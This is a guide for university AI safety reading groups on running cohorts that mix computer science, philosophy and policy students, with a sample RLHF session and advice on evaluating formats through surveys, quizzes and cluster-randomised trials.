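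A group could also meet in a dining hall if most participants have already paid for a meal plan, or tell people to bring food. Either option removes the clash with dinner at no cost to the group, although students without a meal plan would have to buy their own food. For a two-hour session that starts at six, an organiser with a secure budget should probably still provide a simple dinner every week. If the budget covers only four dinners, the first four weeks are the best time to serve them, as long as people know from the start when the food will end.

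## How should discussion work when computer science students sit with philosophy and policy students?

Dinner can get students from different departments talking, but they then have to discuss the same technical paper. Some organisers avoid this difficulty by grouping students by background. Others run cohorts that mix computer science students with students of philosophy, policy or other fields.

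### Sorting or mixing

The organisers of the 2021 online programme ranked participants by their estimated knowledge of AI safety, machine learning expertise and career stage. They divided the ranking into groups of 15 and gave each group three facilitators of a similar level. An algorithm then found three meeting times for each group, each suiting five participants and a facilitator. Facilitators who gave feedback generally thought matching people by expertise was important. In the next round, the organisers also ran separate tracks for technical research and governance. Student organisers who compared notes in 2024 recommended planning different activities for different audiences, for example by splitting introductory cohorts by machine learning experience.

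Matching makes a facilitator's job easier, because a cohort whose members have all trained a neural network doesn't need training explained. But it doesn't make everyone confident. Of the respondents to the 2021 survey, about 83% felt comfortable contributing to discussions, 11% felt they "kind of" could, and 2% felt they couldn't. Since the programme had no unsorted cohorts, nobody knows whether those figures would have been worse without matching.

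Sorting also requires a lot of applicants. If a campus group has ten applicants and only three are from outside computer science, a separate cohort for those three would probably collapse as soon as one left.

Northwestern University's *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* (2025) required no background in computer science, mathematics or machine learning, although its six-week syllabus included RLHF and interpretability. It told applicants that people with technical skills might find the readings easier. AI Safety USC, the student group at the University of Southern California, teaches alignment and governance in a single curriculum, in groups of five to ten. It lists mathematics, computer science, neuroscience, philosophy, law and policy as relevant backgrounds, and warns that people who know one half of the material well may find the other half less interesting. The core reading group at BAISC,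 another AI safety group, also combines technical and policy questions.

The best argument for mixing the students is that many questions in alignment aren't purely technical. Before engineers can train a model to give good answers, somebody has to decide what a good answer is. One participant in the 2021 programme came away thinking that the AI safety community was too insular and needed more contact with other disciplines. The main drawback is that people who already know what a neural network is have to sit through the explanation. Georgia Tech's policy cohorts kept more of their members than its technical ones, but that doesn't show how well a mixed cohort would do.

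An organiser with enough participants for several cohorts should probably group them by machine learning knowledge if the programme is mainly about technical research. Mixed cohorts make more sense when the syllabus covers what AI systems should do or who should control them. Two sorted cohorts could also meet together for a week or two to discuss those questions.

### Words that change meaning between departments

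Misunderstandings can begin with the course description. AI Safety USC defines alignment in terms of "human goals", while Northwestern describes AI safety as making AI serve "human values". A smoker's goal may be to buy cigarettes even though they value their health, so an AI that served the goal would harm their health. A philosophy student may notice this difference at once, while a computer science student may treat the two phrases as interchangeable because both refer to whatever the training is supposed to achieve.

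"Agent" causes more trouble, because people in each field think they already know what it means. In law and economics, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that computer scientists use the word differently, and quotes a definition of an autonomous agent as a system that acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". A lawyer who did that would breach a duty to the client. Philosophers may call a human or an animal an agent, whereas in AI an agent is a computational entity, according to *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023). In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the agent is the learning algorithm. The human, if there is one, is part of the environment that provides the rewards.

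| Word | Machine learning | Philosophy | Law, economics and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A system that senses its environment and acts on it | A being that can act, often for reasons of its own | Someone who acts on behalf of a principal |
| Goal | What training rewards, or what the trained system pursues | What someone intends to bring about | The stated aim of a law or an organisation |
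| Value | The total reward a system can expect from its current situation | What is good, or what someone believes is good | What something is worth, often in money |
| Learning | Adjusting a model's numbers to improve its results | Gaining knowledge or understanding | In economics, forming and refining beliefs about something unknown |

Computer scientists don't all agree with each other either. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) cites a 1995 warning by Wooldridge and Jennings that "agent" might become a "noise term".

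A facilitator can write such words on the board and let anyone ask a speaker to repeat a sentence without them. "The agent has the wrong goal" might become "training rewarded answers that look right, so the model has learned to make answers look right", which a policy student can argue with. When a word has several meanings, it's better to ask which one this week's text uses than which one is correct. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019), which examines how different disciplines use the word "fairness", observes that scholars asked for precision often "double down" on their own field's preconceptions.

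Knowing some computer science doesn't prevent communication problems. *Lexplorer* (2026) describes a project in which legal scholars and specialists in visual analytics, the use of interactive graphics to explore data, had trouble communicating even though the legal scholars knew several other areas of computer science well. A computer science student who has only built websites may be as lost in a paper on interpretability as a philosophy student, and more embarrassed to say so.

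### What counts as a good argument

People may understand every word and still disagree about what would settle a question. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) notes, with some admitted caricature, that a programming languages paper is finished when the proofs are filled in, and a law paper when the footnotes are. "Because Congress said so" is a good answer in law but not in programming. *Computer Assisted Access to Justice via Formal Jurisprudence Modeling* (2019) reports that many programmers, including some of its authors, struggle with fields that contain a range of contradictory opinions.

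Suppose an alignment cohort discusses the claim that a very capable AI would resist being switched off. A computer science student may want to see an experiment. A philosophy student may be satisfied if the conclusion follows from plausible premises, while a policy student may ask who would be responsible and what a government could do about it. Each may think the others are avoiding the question. The facilitator can split the claim into smaller ones. Students can look to experiments to learn whether today's models ever resist being switched off, but they will have to rely largely on argument to decide whether any system with a goal would have a reason to resist. They would still need to discuss what regulators should require, because neither answer settles that.

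*Lexplorer* also describes a power struggle in which the team had to keep renegotiating whose expertise should decide a question. In an alignment cohort, the others are likely to defer to whoever can code. That person explains the paper, so people begin to ask them about everything, including whether a flattering answer wrongs the user, a question that programming knowledge does little to answer. No alignment group has measured how often this happens, but experiments on group decisions suggest that mixed cohorts have a related problem even when everyone is polite.

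### Why groups neglect what only one person knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good qualities, four neutral and four bad. Candidates B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

In some groups, every member read all of this. In the rest, each member read all four of A's bad qualities but only two of the eight good ones, a different two for each member. The group together had all the information, but no member could tell from their own share that A was the best candidate. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The instructions told everyone that other members might know things they didn't.

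Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with divided information, only seven (18%) did, and in all seven at least two members had preferred A from the start. Discussion mostly strengthened the opinions people brought with them. In one version of the experiment, 61% of members preferred B before talking and 75% did afterwards.

Part of Stasser and Titus's explanation is that the more people know a fact, the more likely someone is to mention it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of bringing it up, a cohort of eight will hear a fact that everyone knows 94% of the time, and a fact that only one person knows 30% of the time. People also tend to remember and mention whatever supports the view they already hold.

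In a reading group, the knowledge everyone shares usually comes from the core reading. If the week's text is a technical paper on RLHF, a mixed cohort will tend to talk about the paper. The one person who has studied how regulators inspect medical devices may never bring that up, though it could be the most useful thing anyone in the room knows.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) later confirmed the pattern by combining 72 studies with almost 4,800 groups. Groups spent much more time on information that everyone had. This bias was stronger when the task had no demonstrably right answer, as is true of many questions in alignment, though only four studies in that comparison used such tasks. Groups whose members were similar shared somewhat more information (a correlation of 0.22), so mixed groups, which have the most to gain from sharing, tend to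 share less. Groups with a structured discussion also shared more (a correlation of 0.41).

A meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members had different information than when everyone had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Groups that discussed more of the information only individual members had made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56.

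### Asking for each field's contribution first

These results give a facilitator a good reason to ask students from each field what they can add before asking anyone for an opinion. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, describe an experiment in which some groups exchanged facts about the options before stating their preferences, and others stated their preferences first. The groups that exchanged facts first solved the hidden profile 40% of the time, compared with 7% for the others. In a mixed cohort, a facilitator who opens with "So, is RLHF good enough?" will probably get opinions from the students who feel qualified to give them, and the others will respond to those opinions.

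The whole cohort should also know who has studied what. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (Stasser et al., 1995), groups of three read different versions of a murder mystery and tried to identify the culprit. They did better, and mentioned more of the clues that only one member had, when the researchers told everyone who had extra information about each suspect. Telling only the person who had the extra information made no such difference. So a private message encouraging the philosophy student to speak up may not achieve much. It would be better to tell the group, "Ana has studied consent in medical ethics, and she'll start us off on what raters can agree to on a user's behalf."

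It may help to call on the computer science students last. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* reports that people the group already considers capable are more willing to mention things that nobody else knows. People with less status can gain respect by repeating what everyone knows, and may later risk sharing something new. If the computer science students have the most status, they can probably wait five minutes and still feel confident enough to speak, while a policy student who has just heard four technical answers may decide that their own point is irrelevant.

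None of this guarantees a good discussion, since 60% of the groups that exchanged facts first still failed. Nicholson and colleagues also cite an estimate that nearly half of all groups would fail even if members shared everything, because people give too much weight to facts that support their first choice. The researchers also designed these tasks to have a best answer. A philosophy student in an alignment cohort is more likely to contribute a distinction or an objection than a missing fact, and nobody can count the distinctions and objections a group overlooked.

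Asking someone to speak for their field can also go wrong. A second-year philosophy student may have studied only logic and Plato, and won't want to be treated as the cohort's authority on ethics. The application form should ask what people have studied or worked on, and the facilitator should check with them before assigning them a question. Policy students should also be free to ask about the algorithm.

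### Not wanting to feel stupid

People BlueDot Impact interviewed in 2024 said they didn't want to feel dumb when they didn't understand technical material. Their technical backgrounds varied, and they found the sessions on RLHF and interpretability particularly hard. It helped when the facilitator encouraged them and when others in the cohort admitted they were struggling with the readings. A good icebreaker made people more willing to risk saying something wrong, because they learned that the others were in a similar position.

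In a mixed cohort, other participants may not share a student's confusion. The facilitator can still normalize it by naming a passage they found hard, or by asking a computer science student to name one. It also helps if the same students aren't always the confused ones. When the reading is on moral theory, the computer science students will have to ask what "consequentialist" means.

Discussion across disciplines can be harder when friends from the same course sit together. At a programme in Christchurch, New Zealand, where most participants studied computer science, people often stayed with their existing social groups, and the organiser thought this made them less willing to share views they were unsure of. Assigning pairs is a simple way to split up friends.

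Some participants in BlueDot's governance course wanted fewer breakout rooms and more discussion in the whole group. The alignment participants BlueDot interviewed did not ask for this, although the two courses had about the same number of breakouts. BlueDot thinks the difference was probably due to the content or the audience. People may be able to follow and join a policy argument in a group of eight, but need a smaller group to work out how a reward model works. If so, a mixed cohort should do its technical work in pairs and then discuss as a whole group what should be done in response. But this is a guess based on two self-selected groups.

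### Courses that have mixed students

University AI courses for students of all subjects have dealt with the same range of backgrounds, mostly by teaching less of the technical material. *From Understanding to Creation* (2026) compares several of these courses and concludes that those for non-experts consistently choose breadth over depth. Their students learn about AI systems but don't build, probe or evaluate any.

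Such courses can make people feel better informed without giving them a firm grasp of how the technology works. *We Are AI* (2025) evaluated a public course on responsible AI that used small learning circles with trained facilitators, a format very close to a cohort. In two rounds in 2023, participants' average self-rated understanding rose from about 4.1 to 6.3 out of 10 and from 4.2 to 5.9. Most still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate. The first round had only 15 participants, 12 of whom completed both surveys, and the surveys measured confidence rather than knowledge.

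An alignment group can't leave out the algorithms, because many of the arguments depend on them. An online course at the University of Texas at Austin, open to anyone, offers a better model. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) explains that the organisers asked lecturers to assume no technical knowledge, so they added short technical primers where the material required them. A second 2025 paper with the same title describes a full-scale version of the course, which put students into new, random chat groups every week. The quality of these chats varied a good deal. The teachers would have preferred to mix students deliberately by background and comfort with online chat, perhaps using a survey at the start of term, but their software couldn't do it. A facilitator with eight people can do this by hand.

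Teachers of mixed classes tend to think the variety helps. *Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Life 2.0* (2024) reports that legal perspectives from lawyers and technical insights from computer science students enriched each discussion. This is the teachers' own judgement, and they didn't compare their course with one whose students all came from the same department.

*Bridging Cybersecurity Practice and Law* (2025) shows how to write tasks that need more than one field. Its curriculum for law and computer science students is built around six cyberattacks, each with a practical lab and legal readings. For a ransomware attack, students break into a practice computer and study the laws on reporting data breaches. One topic is which technical facts trigger a legal duty to report, a question that requires knowing both what the attacker reached and what the law covers.

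Harvard's Embedded EthiCS brings ethics teaching into computer science courses. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) includes a survey on whether students found an ethics guest lecture interesting and whether it helped them think more clearly about the moral issues. A reading group with only computer science members could copy this by inviting a philosophy student for one evening, though a guest can't build the trust that comes from eight weeks together.

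None of these courses randomly assigned students to mixed or single-subject groups. They give organisers some ideas for teaching a mixed cohort but no evidence that mixing improves learning.

### A session on RLHF for eight people

Suppose a cohort of four computer science students, two philosophy students and two policy students has an hour left after reading a short introduction to RLHF. The facilitator describes a case in which someone with a serious cancer asks a chatbot about their chances. One possible answer gives the five-year survival rate in its first sentence. The other is reassuring, says that every patient is different and suggests talking to a doctor, but gives no figure. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer the reassuring answer. The facilitator asks what the company training the chatbot should do with that vote.

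| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Primer, in which everyone votes on the two answers as if they were raters |
| 10–15 | Each field writes down its answer to its own question |
| 15–24 | Each field reports for three minutes, with computer science last |
| 24–36 | Mixed pairs explain each other's points and draft a recommendation |
| 36–51 | Two groups of four each write a joint answer |
| 51–60 | The groups swap answers and discuss the differences |

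The primer has to explain only one number, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers. With the usual formula, equal scores mean raters will split evenly, and a gap of one point means about 73% of them will prefer the higher-scoring answer. A 60–40 vote corresponds to a gap of about 0.4. The facilitator should stop there and ask a philosophy or policy student to explain in their own words what a high score means.

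Students from each field get a question they are best placed to answer. If they might not know enough to answer it, the facilitator can give them a half-page card with the main facts.

The policy students consider who chose the raters, what instructions the raters received, and what an outside inspector would need to see. They might point out that the company could have got a different result by hiring cancer patients, or by telling raters to reward directness. A 60–40 vote therefore depends partly on decisions that may be unknown outside the company.

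The philosophy students are asked what the vote is evidence of. It could show that raters like the reassuring answer, that the answer is better for the patient, or that it is the right thing to say. Any one of these can be true without the others. A healthy rater may like a comforting reply that a patient with decisions to make would resent, and even a patient who likes the reply may be worse off without the figure.

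The computer science students work out how training will treat a narrow majority. Suppose the model originally gives the two answers equally often. If the usual penalty for drifting from the original model has a strength of 1, the standard formula predicts that the trained model will reassure people 60% of the time, in line with the vote. If the penalty is only 0.1, the figure rises to 98%. The model then rarely gives the survival rate, which 40 raters wanted, though nobody decided to ignore them.

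A cohort that talked only about the reading would probably miss at least one of these points, which together change the question. The policy and philosophy students may have assumed that the model would reflect the split among raters, and the computer science students may have assumed that the majority was right.

Next, each computer science student pairs up with someone from another field. As in a teach-swap-explain, each person has to explain the other's point before they draft anything. The philosophy or policy student should explain first so that the pair doesn't turn into a machine learning tutorial. If both get stuck on the technical part, they can look at the card.

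Two pairs then join up, so that each group of four has two computer science students, one philosophy student and one policy student. A joint answer might read:

> The company should not train on this vote yet. It should write a third answer that asks whether the person wants a figure, and have patients as well as ordinary raters compare all three. It should publish the instructions it gave them. We disagree about whether a chatbot should ever withhold a figure that someone has asked for.

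*Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* notes that groups' written summaries, like their discussions, tend to favour what most members already knew. So the facilitator should check that each written answer uses something from all three fields, and ask about whatever is missing. It also helps to have someone from outside the speaker's field write down each point, because they will have to ask what it means.

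The format still works if somebody is absent. If one of the two policy students is away, one group will have three members and no policy student, and the remaining policy student can visit it for a few minutes before it finishes. If both are away, the facilitator can give their card to a computer science student, who may find the question harder than expected.

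## How can organisers tell whether a format works?

Organisers can usually tell within an hour whether people enjoyed a new exercise. It is much harder to tell whether people learned more than they would have in an open discussion, or whether the exercise led more of them to come back. Groups mostly measure five things.

| Outcome | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Whether the people who answered liked the programme | Whether they would have learned more in another format |
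| Attendance | Whether people kept coming, including those who ignore surveys | Why they came, or what they learned |
| Understanding | Whether people can explain or use an idea | Whether the format taught it to them, unless there is a comparison |
| Interest in a safety career | Whether the plans of those who answered changed | Whether they heard both sides of the argument |
| Later work in the field | Whether people took it up | Whether they would have done so anyway |

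Ratings are the easiest evidence to collect, but they barely distinguish one format from another. Harvard's autumn 2022 programme, with the reading done in session, got an overall rating of 8.6 out of 10. The 2021 online programme, with the reading done at home, got 8.5 for how likely participants were to recommend it. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, and people who stay in a voluntary programme until the final survey nearly always like it.

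Ratings can also favour the wrong format. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* found the reverse, possibly because medical students judge their own learning better than undergraduates do.

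Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, measured both knowledge and satisfaction. They randomly assigned tutorial groups to an active workshop, where students took part in an experiment and analysed their own data, or to one where students only heard about the experiment and used ready-made data. Among the 39 students who answered the questionnaire, those in the active workshop showed more knowledge and confidence but did not rate it more highly, so an organiser who looked only at ratings would have had no reason to prefer it.

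Many organisers care most about whether participants go on to work in the field, but this is the least informative measure of a format. Jones notes that even with perfect information about graduates, BlueDot would have to wait a long time for results, because most people need further training first. People who end up in the field also tend to be those who already wanted to work in it. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships and jobs in 2025-26, and notes that almost everyone who succeeds in this way had expressed an interest in AI safety early on. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 80% of the alumni in its dataset now work in AI safety, but they came from programmes such as MATS, which train people who have already decided to try the work.

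### The Harvard survey

Participants in Harvard's autumn 2022 programme rated how far they were considering a career in AI safety. The average rose from 4.7 out of 10 before the programme to 7.4 afterwards. But only about 45% of people answered the first survey and about 65% the last, and about 40% left in between. The organisers said that selection effects probably caused part of the rise.

Only about 60% of the starters remained, so the 65% is presumably a share of those who stayed. If so, about 45 of every 100 starters answered the first survey and 39 answered the last, and some of the 39 may not have been among the 45.

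An average can rise a long way without anybody changing their mind. Suppose ten people start a programme, and their interest in a safety career is 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The average is 4.7. If the four least interested people leave, the average rises to 6.5. If only the four most interested of the remaining six then fill in the final survey, it rises to 7.5.

Dropout is less orderly in real groups. If the four who left had scored 1, 2, 4 and 7, the remaining six would average 5.5, and dropout would account for less than a third of a rise as large as Harvard's. Missing answers to the first survey could even make a real change look smaller than it was. If the keenest people were the most likely to answer that survey, the true starting average was below 4.7.

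If the 39 people who answered at the end averaged 7.4 and the other 61 still averaged 4.7, the average for all 100 starters would be about 5.8, a rise of about one point instead of 2.7.

The organisers could have removed much of the doubt by giving each person a code and comparing only those who answered both surveys. In the invented example, the four people who answered both would have averaged 7.5 before and after. *We Are AI* came closer to this, since 12 of 15 participants (80%) in one round and 18 of 26 (69%) in the other completed both surveys. It reports higher completion rates, 92% and 86%, because it leaves out people who skipped the first survey.

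Even a perfect response rate wouldn't have shown what in-session reading contributed at Harvard, because everybody in the programme read in session.

### Career interest in other programmes

Two other programmes asked similar questions and found smaller changes.

| Programme | Question | Before | After | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, autumn 2022 | How far are you considering a career in AI safety? (out of 10) | 4.7 | 7.4 | About 45%, then about 65% |
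| Online programme, summer 2021 | How likely are you to pursue a career in AI safety? | 57.5% | 68.0% | Up to 83 of 168, with both questions asked at the end |
| University of British Columbia, autumn 2024 | Do you intend to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI? (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.69 | 22 people, then 16 |

The 2021 organisers report a 10% increase, meaning about ten percentage points. They asked both questions in the final survey, partly because people have a reason to exaggerate their interest when they apply. Since the same people answered both questions, dropout alone can't produce a rise. But the people who left may have changed their minds less, or in the other direction.

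This method depends on memory, however. Schiekirka, Anders and Raupach (2014), in *Assessment of two different types of bias*, had 83 medical students rate their knowledge of heart disease at the start and end of a six-week course. At the end, the students also rated how much they had known at the start. They had made 58.9% of the possible improvement when measured against their original ratings, and 62.2% when measured against the remembered ones. The bias was small, but people may misremember their career plans more than their past knowledge. Schiekirka and colleagues also cite a trial in which students reported considerable improvement after a course that didn't work, perhaps because they assumed that a course must have taught them something.

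At British Columbia, dropout could explain the entire rise. The scores of the 22 people who answered in the first session totalled about 75, and those of the 16 who answered in the seventh totalled about 59. If those 16 were among the original 22 and nobody changed their mind, the other six must have averaged about 2.7 at the start. That is plausible for people who later left, but the answers were anonymous, so nobody can check. The median was 3.5 both times, and one of the organisers concludes in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that the programme's effect on career plans was probably modest at best. The organisers know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and guess that the group influenced some of them.

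These results don't show that Harvard's format was better than British Columbia's. Both groups read in session for about half of a two-hour meeting, and it is easier to consider a career than to intend to pursue one.

Career interest is also an odd way to judge teaching. In 2021, 42% of respondents said they had become more concerned about AI risk, 5% had become less concerned and 49% hadn't changed. A group could probably raise the share who become more concerned by cutting the best counterarguments from the syllabus. If the aim is to help people form their own views, the organiser should also ask them to state the strongest objection to their current view.

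### Checking what people remember

BlueDot Impact ran a more useful test when it asked participants in its June 2024 course to explain RLHF about eight weeks after they had studied it. Most remembered the general idea and its main weaknesses, but few could explain the steps in detail. Some mentioned the reward model or the scores it learns to predict, and some recalled a diagram from the course.

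The interviewers had a model answer in mind, which makes the interviews better evidence than asking people whether they feel they understand RLHF. But they had no earlier test to compare the answers with, and no answers from people who had dropped out. The results are also open to interpretation, since Jones used them as one reason to conclude that participants picked up the course's content very well, while a stricter examiner might have failed most participants on the mechanism.

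An organiser can avoid arguments about marking by deciding in advance what earns a point. An explanation of RLHF, for example, could earn one point for each of four statements: raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, developers then train the language model to score well on the reward model, and a penalty keeps the language model from changing too much. The marker should not know which format each person had.

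### Why last term is a poor comparison

Organisers who try a new format for a term and compare the results with the previous term's can't be sure the format caused any difference, because other things change too. In autumn 2025, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative accepted about 39% of its technical applicants, and about half of those accepted were in in-person cohorts. In the spring it accepted 77%, and about three quarters were in person. If the group had also moved its reading into the session that spring, nobody could have separated the effect of the new format from that of easier admission and more in-person meetings.

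When a group changes its format, it often changes its facilitators and syllabus too. When the Harvard group moved the newcomers' reading into its sessions, it also replaced many of the texts and lengthened the programme. Results can differ a good deal even when the format stays the same. In autumn 2022, Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment ran the same programme on campuses a couple of miles apart, and far more people dropped out at MIT.

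Between March and June 2024, the share of BlueDot's submitted projects that judges considered high-quality rose from 42% to 56%. BlueDot had started keeping cohorts together, providing templates, asking for more peer feedback and showing people examples of good projects, so nobody can tell which change helped.

A before-and-after survey of a single group has the same weakness. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports students' confidence in weeks 1 and 13, but presents the results as preliminary and not as evidence of the teaching's effect, because there was no control group.

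Running both formats in the same term is a better test, but not if participants choose between them. People with a lot of coursework will tend to pick the cohort without homework, and may then leave because of their coursework rather than the format.

### A fair test

An organiser could compare reading at home with reading in session as follows.

1. Accept people and ask when they are free, after telling them that some cohorts will have homework and that they can't choose.
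2. Form cohorts of eight, all with the same texts and the same two hours a week in total.
3. Give each facilitator two cohorts, and toss a coin to decide which of them reads at home.
4. Announce the formats only after everyone has confirmed their place.
5. At the end, count attendance as a share of everyone on the original list, including people who never turned up.

The coin flip assigns a whole cohort to one format because half of a cohort can't read in silence while the other half waits to talk. A trial that randomises whole groups is called cluster-randomised. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) advises recruiting people before randomising the clusters wherever possible. Otherwise someone who dislikes homework may turn down a place in a cohort that reads at home but accept one in a cohort that reads during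 the session, and the two groups will differ before the first session.

They also put the theoretical minimum at four clusters for each option. Six cohorts can be divided into two sets of three in only 20 ways, so even the most lopsided result would arise by chance one time in ten. Eight cohorts can be divided into two sets of four in 70 ways, which brings that chance below 3%. Tossing a coin within pairs allows fewer arrangements, so a trial with paired cohorts needs at least six pairs. Meeting these minimums makes a clear result possible, but not necessarily likely.

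Animal Advocacy Careers, an organisation in a neighbouring field, has already run a randomised trial with individual applicants, described in its *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*. It randomly invited 161 of 321 applicants to a nine-week online course on helping animals effectively and turned the rest away. Six months later, the invited group reported more promising changes to their career plans. But people who had been turned away were less likely to answer the follow-up survey, so comparing the respondents in the two groups was no longer fair. Another organisation reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant.

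An alignment group could copy two things that Animal Advocacy Careers did well. It analysed everyone it had invited and had data for, not just the 42 people who finished the course. It also looked up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn, which doesn't depend on anyone answering a survey. An attendance register doesn't depend on survey answers either, so retention is a good main outcome for a first trial.

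### How many cohorts the test needs

Suppose half of the people in ordinary cohorts stay to the end, and the organisers want to be able to detect a rise to 65%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, work through these same percentages. The number of people needed for each format is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² = 7.84 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 167.

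The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, which is how often the trial would show a difference if the formats were equally good. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it really is 15 points. The second bracket measures how much retention varies from person to person. The last term is the difference squared, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

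This calculation treats the 167 people as independent, but members of a cohort share a facilitator and a time slot, and they influence one another. One bad evening can drive away three of them. The intra-cohort correlation measures how similar members of the same cohort are in whether they stay. A value of 0 means that knowing one person stayed doesn't help predict whether the others did, and a value of 1 means that the whole cohort stays or leaves together.

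Naqvi and colleagues give a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for this correlation in similar kinds of teaching. With cohorts of eight and a correlation of 0.1, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7, called the design effect. Each format then needs 167 × 1.7, or about 284 people. That is 35.5 cohorts, so the trial needs 36 cohorts per format, or 72 cohorts and 576 people altogether.

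| Retention rises from 50% to | People per format if independent | People per format with a design effect of 1.7 | Cohorts of eight per format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 385 | 655 | 82 |
| 65% | 167 | 284 | 36 |
| 70% | 91 | 155 | 20 |
| 80% | 36 | 62 | 8 |

The true correlation for alignment cohorts is unknown. To detect a rise to 65%, the trial would need 23 cohorts per format if the correlation were 0.01 and 51 if it were 0.2. It could be as high as 0.2, since some of the 2021 cohorts dwindled to nothing while others thrived. A trial with few cohorts also needs a few extra because its statistical estimates are less reliable, so the last row of the table is a little optimistic.

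Organisers don't need to recruit extra people to allow for dropout, because dropout is the outcome they are measuring. They would need to if the main outcome were a final quiz. Cohorts would also be uneven in size by the time of the quiz, and Hemming and Taljaard suggest adding 25% more clusters to protect against that, which would raise the number of cohorts from 36 to 45.

No campus group is nearly this large. Harvard and MIT ran 13 cohorts in autumn 2022, and at that rate the trial would take six terms. The 2021 online programme had 28 facilitators, five of whom led two cohorts, so it would have supplied fewer than half of the cohorts required. Expecting a rise of 15 points from moving the reading is also optimistic, because differences between two active ways of teaching are usually small, according to Naqvi and colleagues.

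### What a single group can learn

A group with four cohorts can still run useful tests if it chooses a question that doesn't take a whole term to answer. One option is to switch formats from week to week. In weeks three to six, cohorts A and B read at home in the odd weeks and in session in the even weeks, while C and D do the opposite. Each cohort tries both formats, and each text is read in both, so neither a strong cohort nor an easy text will automatically favour one format. Hemming and Taljaard call this kind of crossover the best way to learn more from a fixed number of clusters, provided the effects of one period don't carry over into the next.

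Organisers could measure the outcome with a three-question quiz at the start of the following session. After the RLHF week, the facilitator might ask what the reward model learns from, why a false answer could get a high score, and what the penalty is for. People answer in writing without their notes, which takes five minutes and probably helps them remember the material. The organiser should record how many people are absent at each quiz, since a format that drives away the weakest students will appear to raise the average score. This design can't measure how well each format keeps people in the group, because someone who leaves in week six has experienced both.

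Organisers can also test one part of a session. Allen and Baughman kept their two workshops identical apart from the experiment, and an organiser could do the same with a single prompt or exercise. Harvard and MIT sometimes gave different texts to different cohorts in the same week. They didn't assign the texts at random or publish any results, but assigning them by coin flip and giving a short quiz would have made this a small experiment with little extra work.

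Testing a format with two cohorts can quickly reveal practical problems, such as a text that takes 40 minutes instead of 20 or a quiz question that nobody can answer, but two cohorts are too few to compare retention. If four of eight people stay in one cohort and six of eight in the other, the difference is 25 percentage points. But the usual 95% range for the true difference runs from about 21 points in favour of the first format to 71 in favour of the second, even if the members of each cohort are treated as independent. Organisers who publish the two counts should also publish that range. For the same reason, Naqvi and colleagues advise against using the effect found in a pilot to plan a larger trial. A pilot is better for estimating dropout and checking whether facilitators follow the plan.

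Several groups could run the full trial together. Eighteen groups with four cohorts each would provide the 72 cohorts, and each group would only have to toss a coin twice. The groups would need to agree beforehand on the texts, the quiz and who counts as a starter, then record each person's cohort, format, facilitator and attendance under a code instead of a name.

Randomising formats within each group matters more than the total number of participants. If groups combined their existing records, and the selective universities happened to read in session while the others set homework, organisers couldn't separate the effect of the format from differences between the universities, even with a thousand participants. Kairos already mentors organisers at many campuses, so it could randomly assign the formats for them and keep the shared records.
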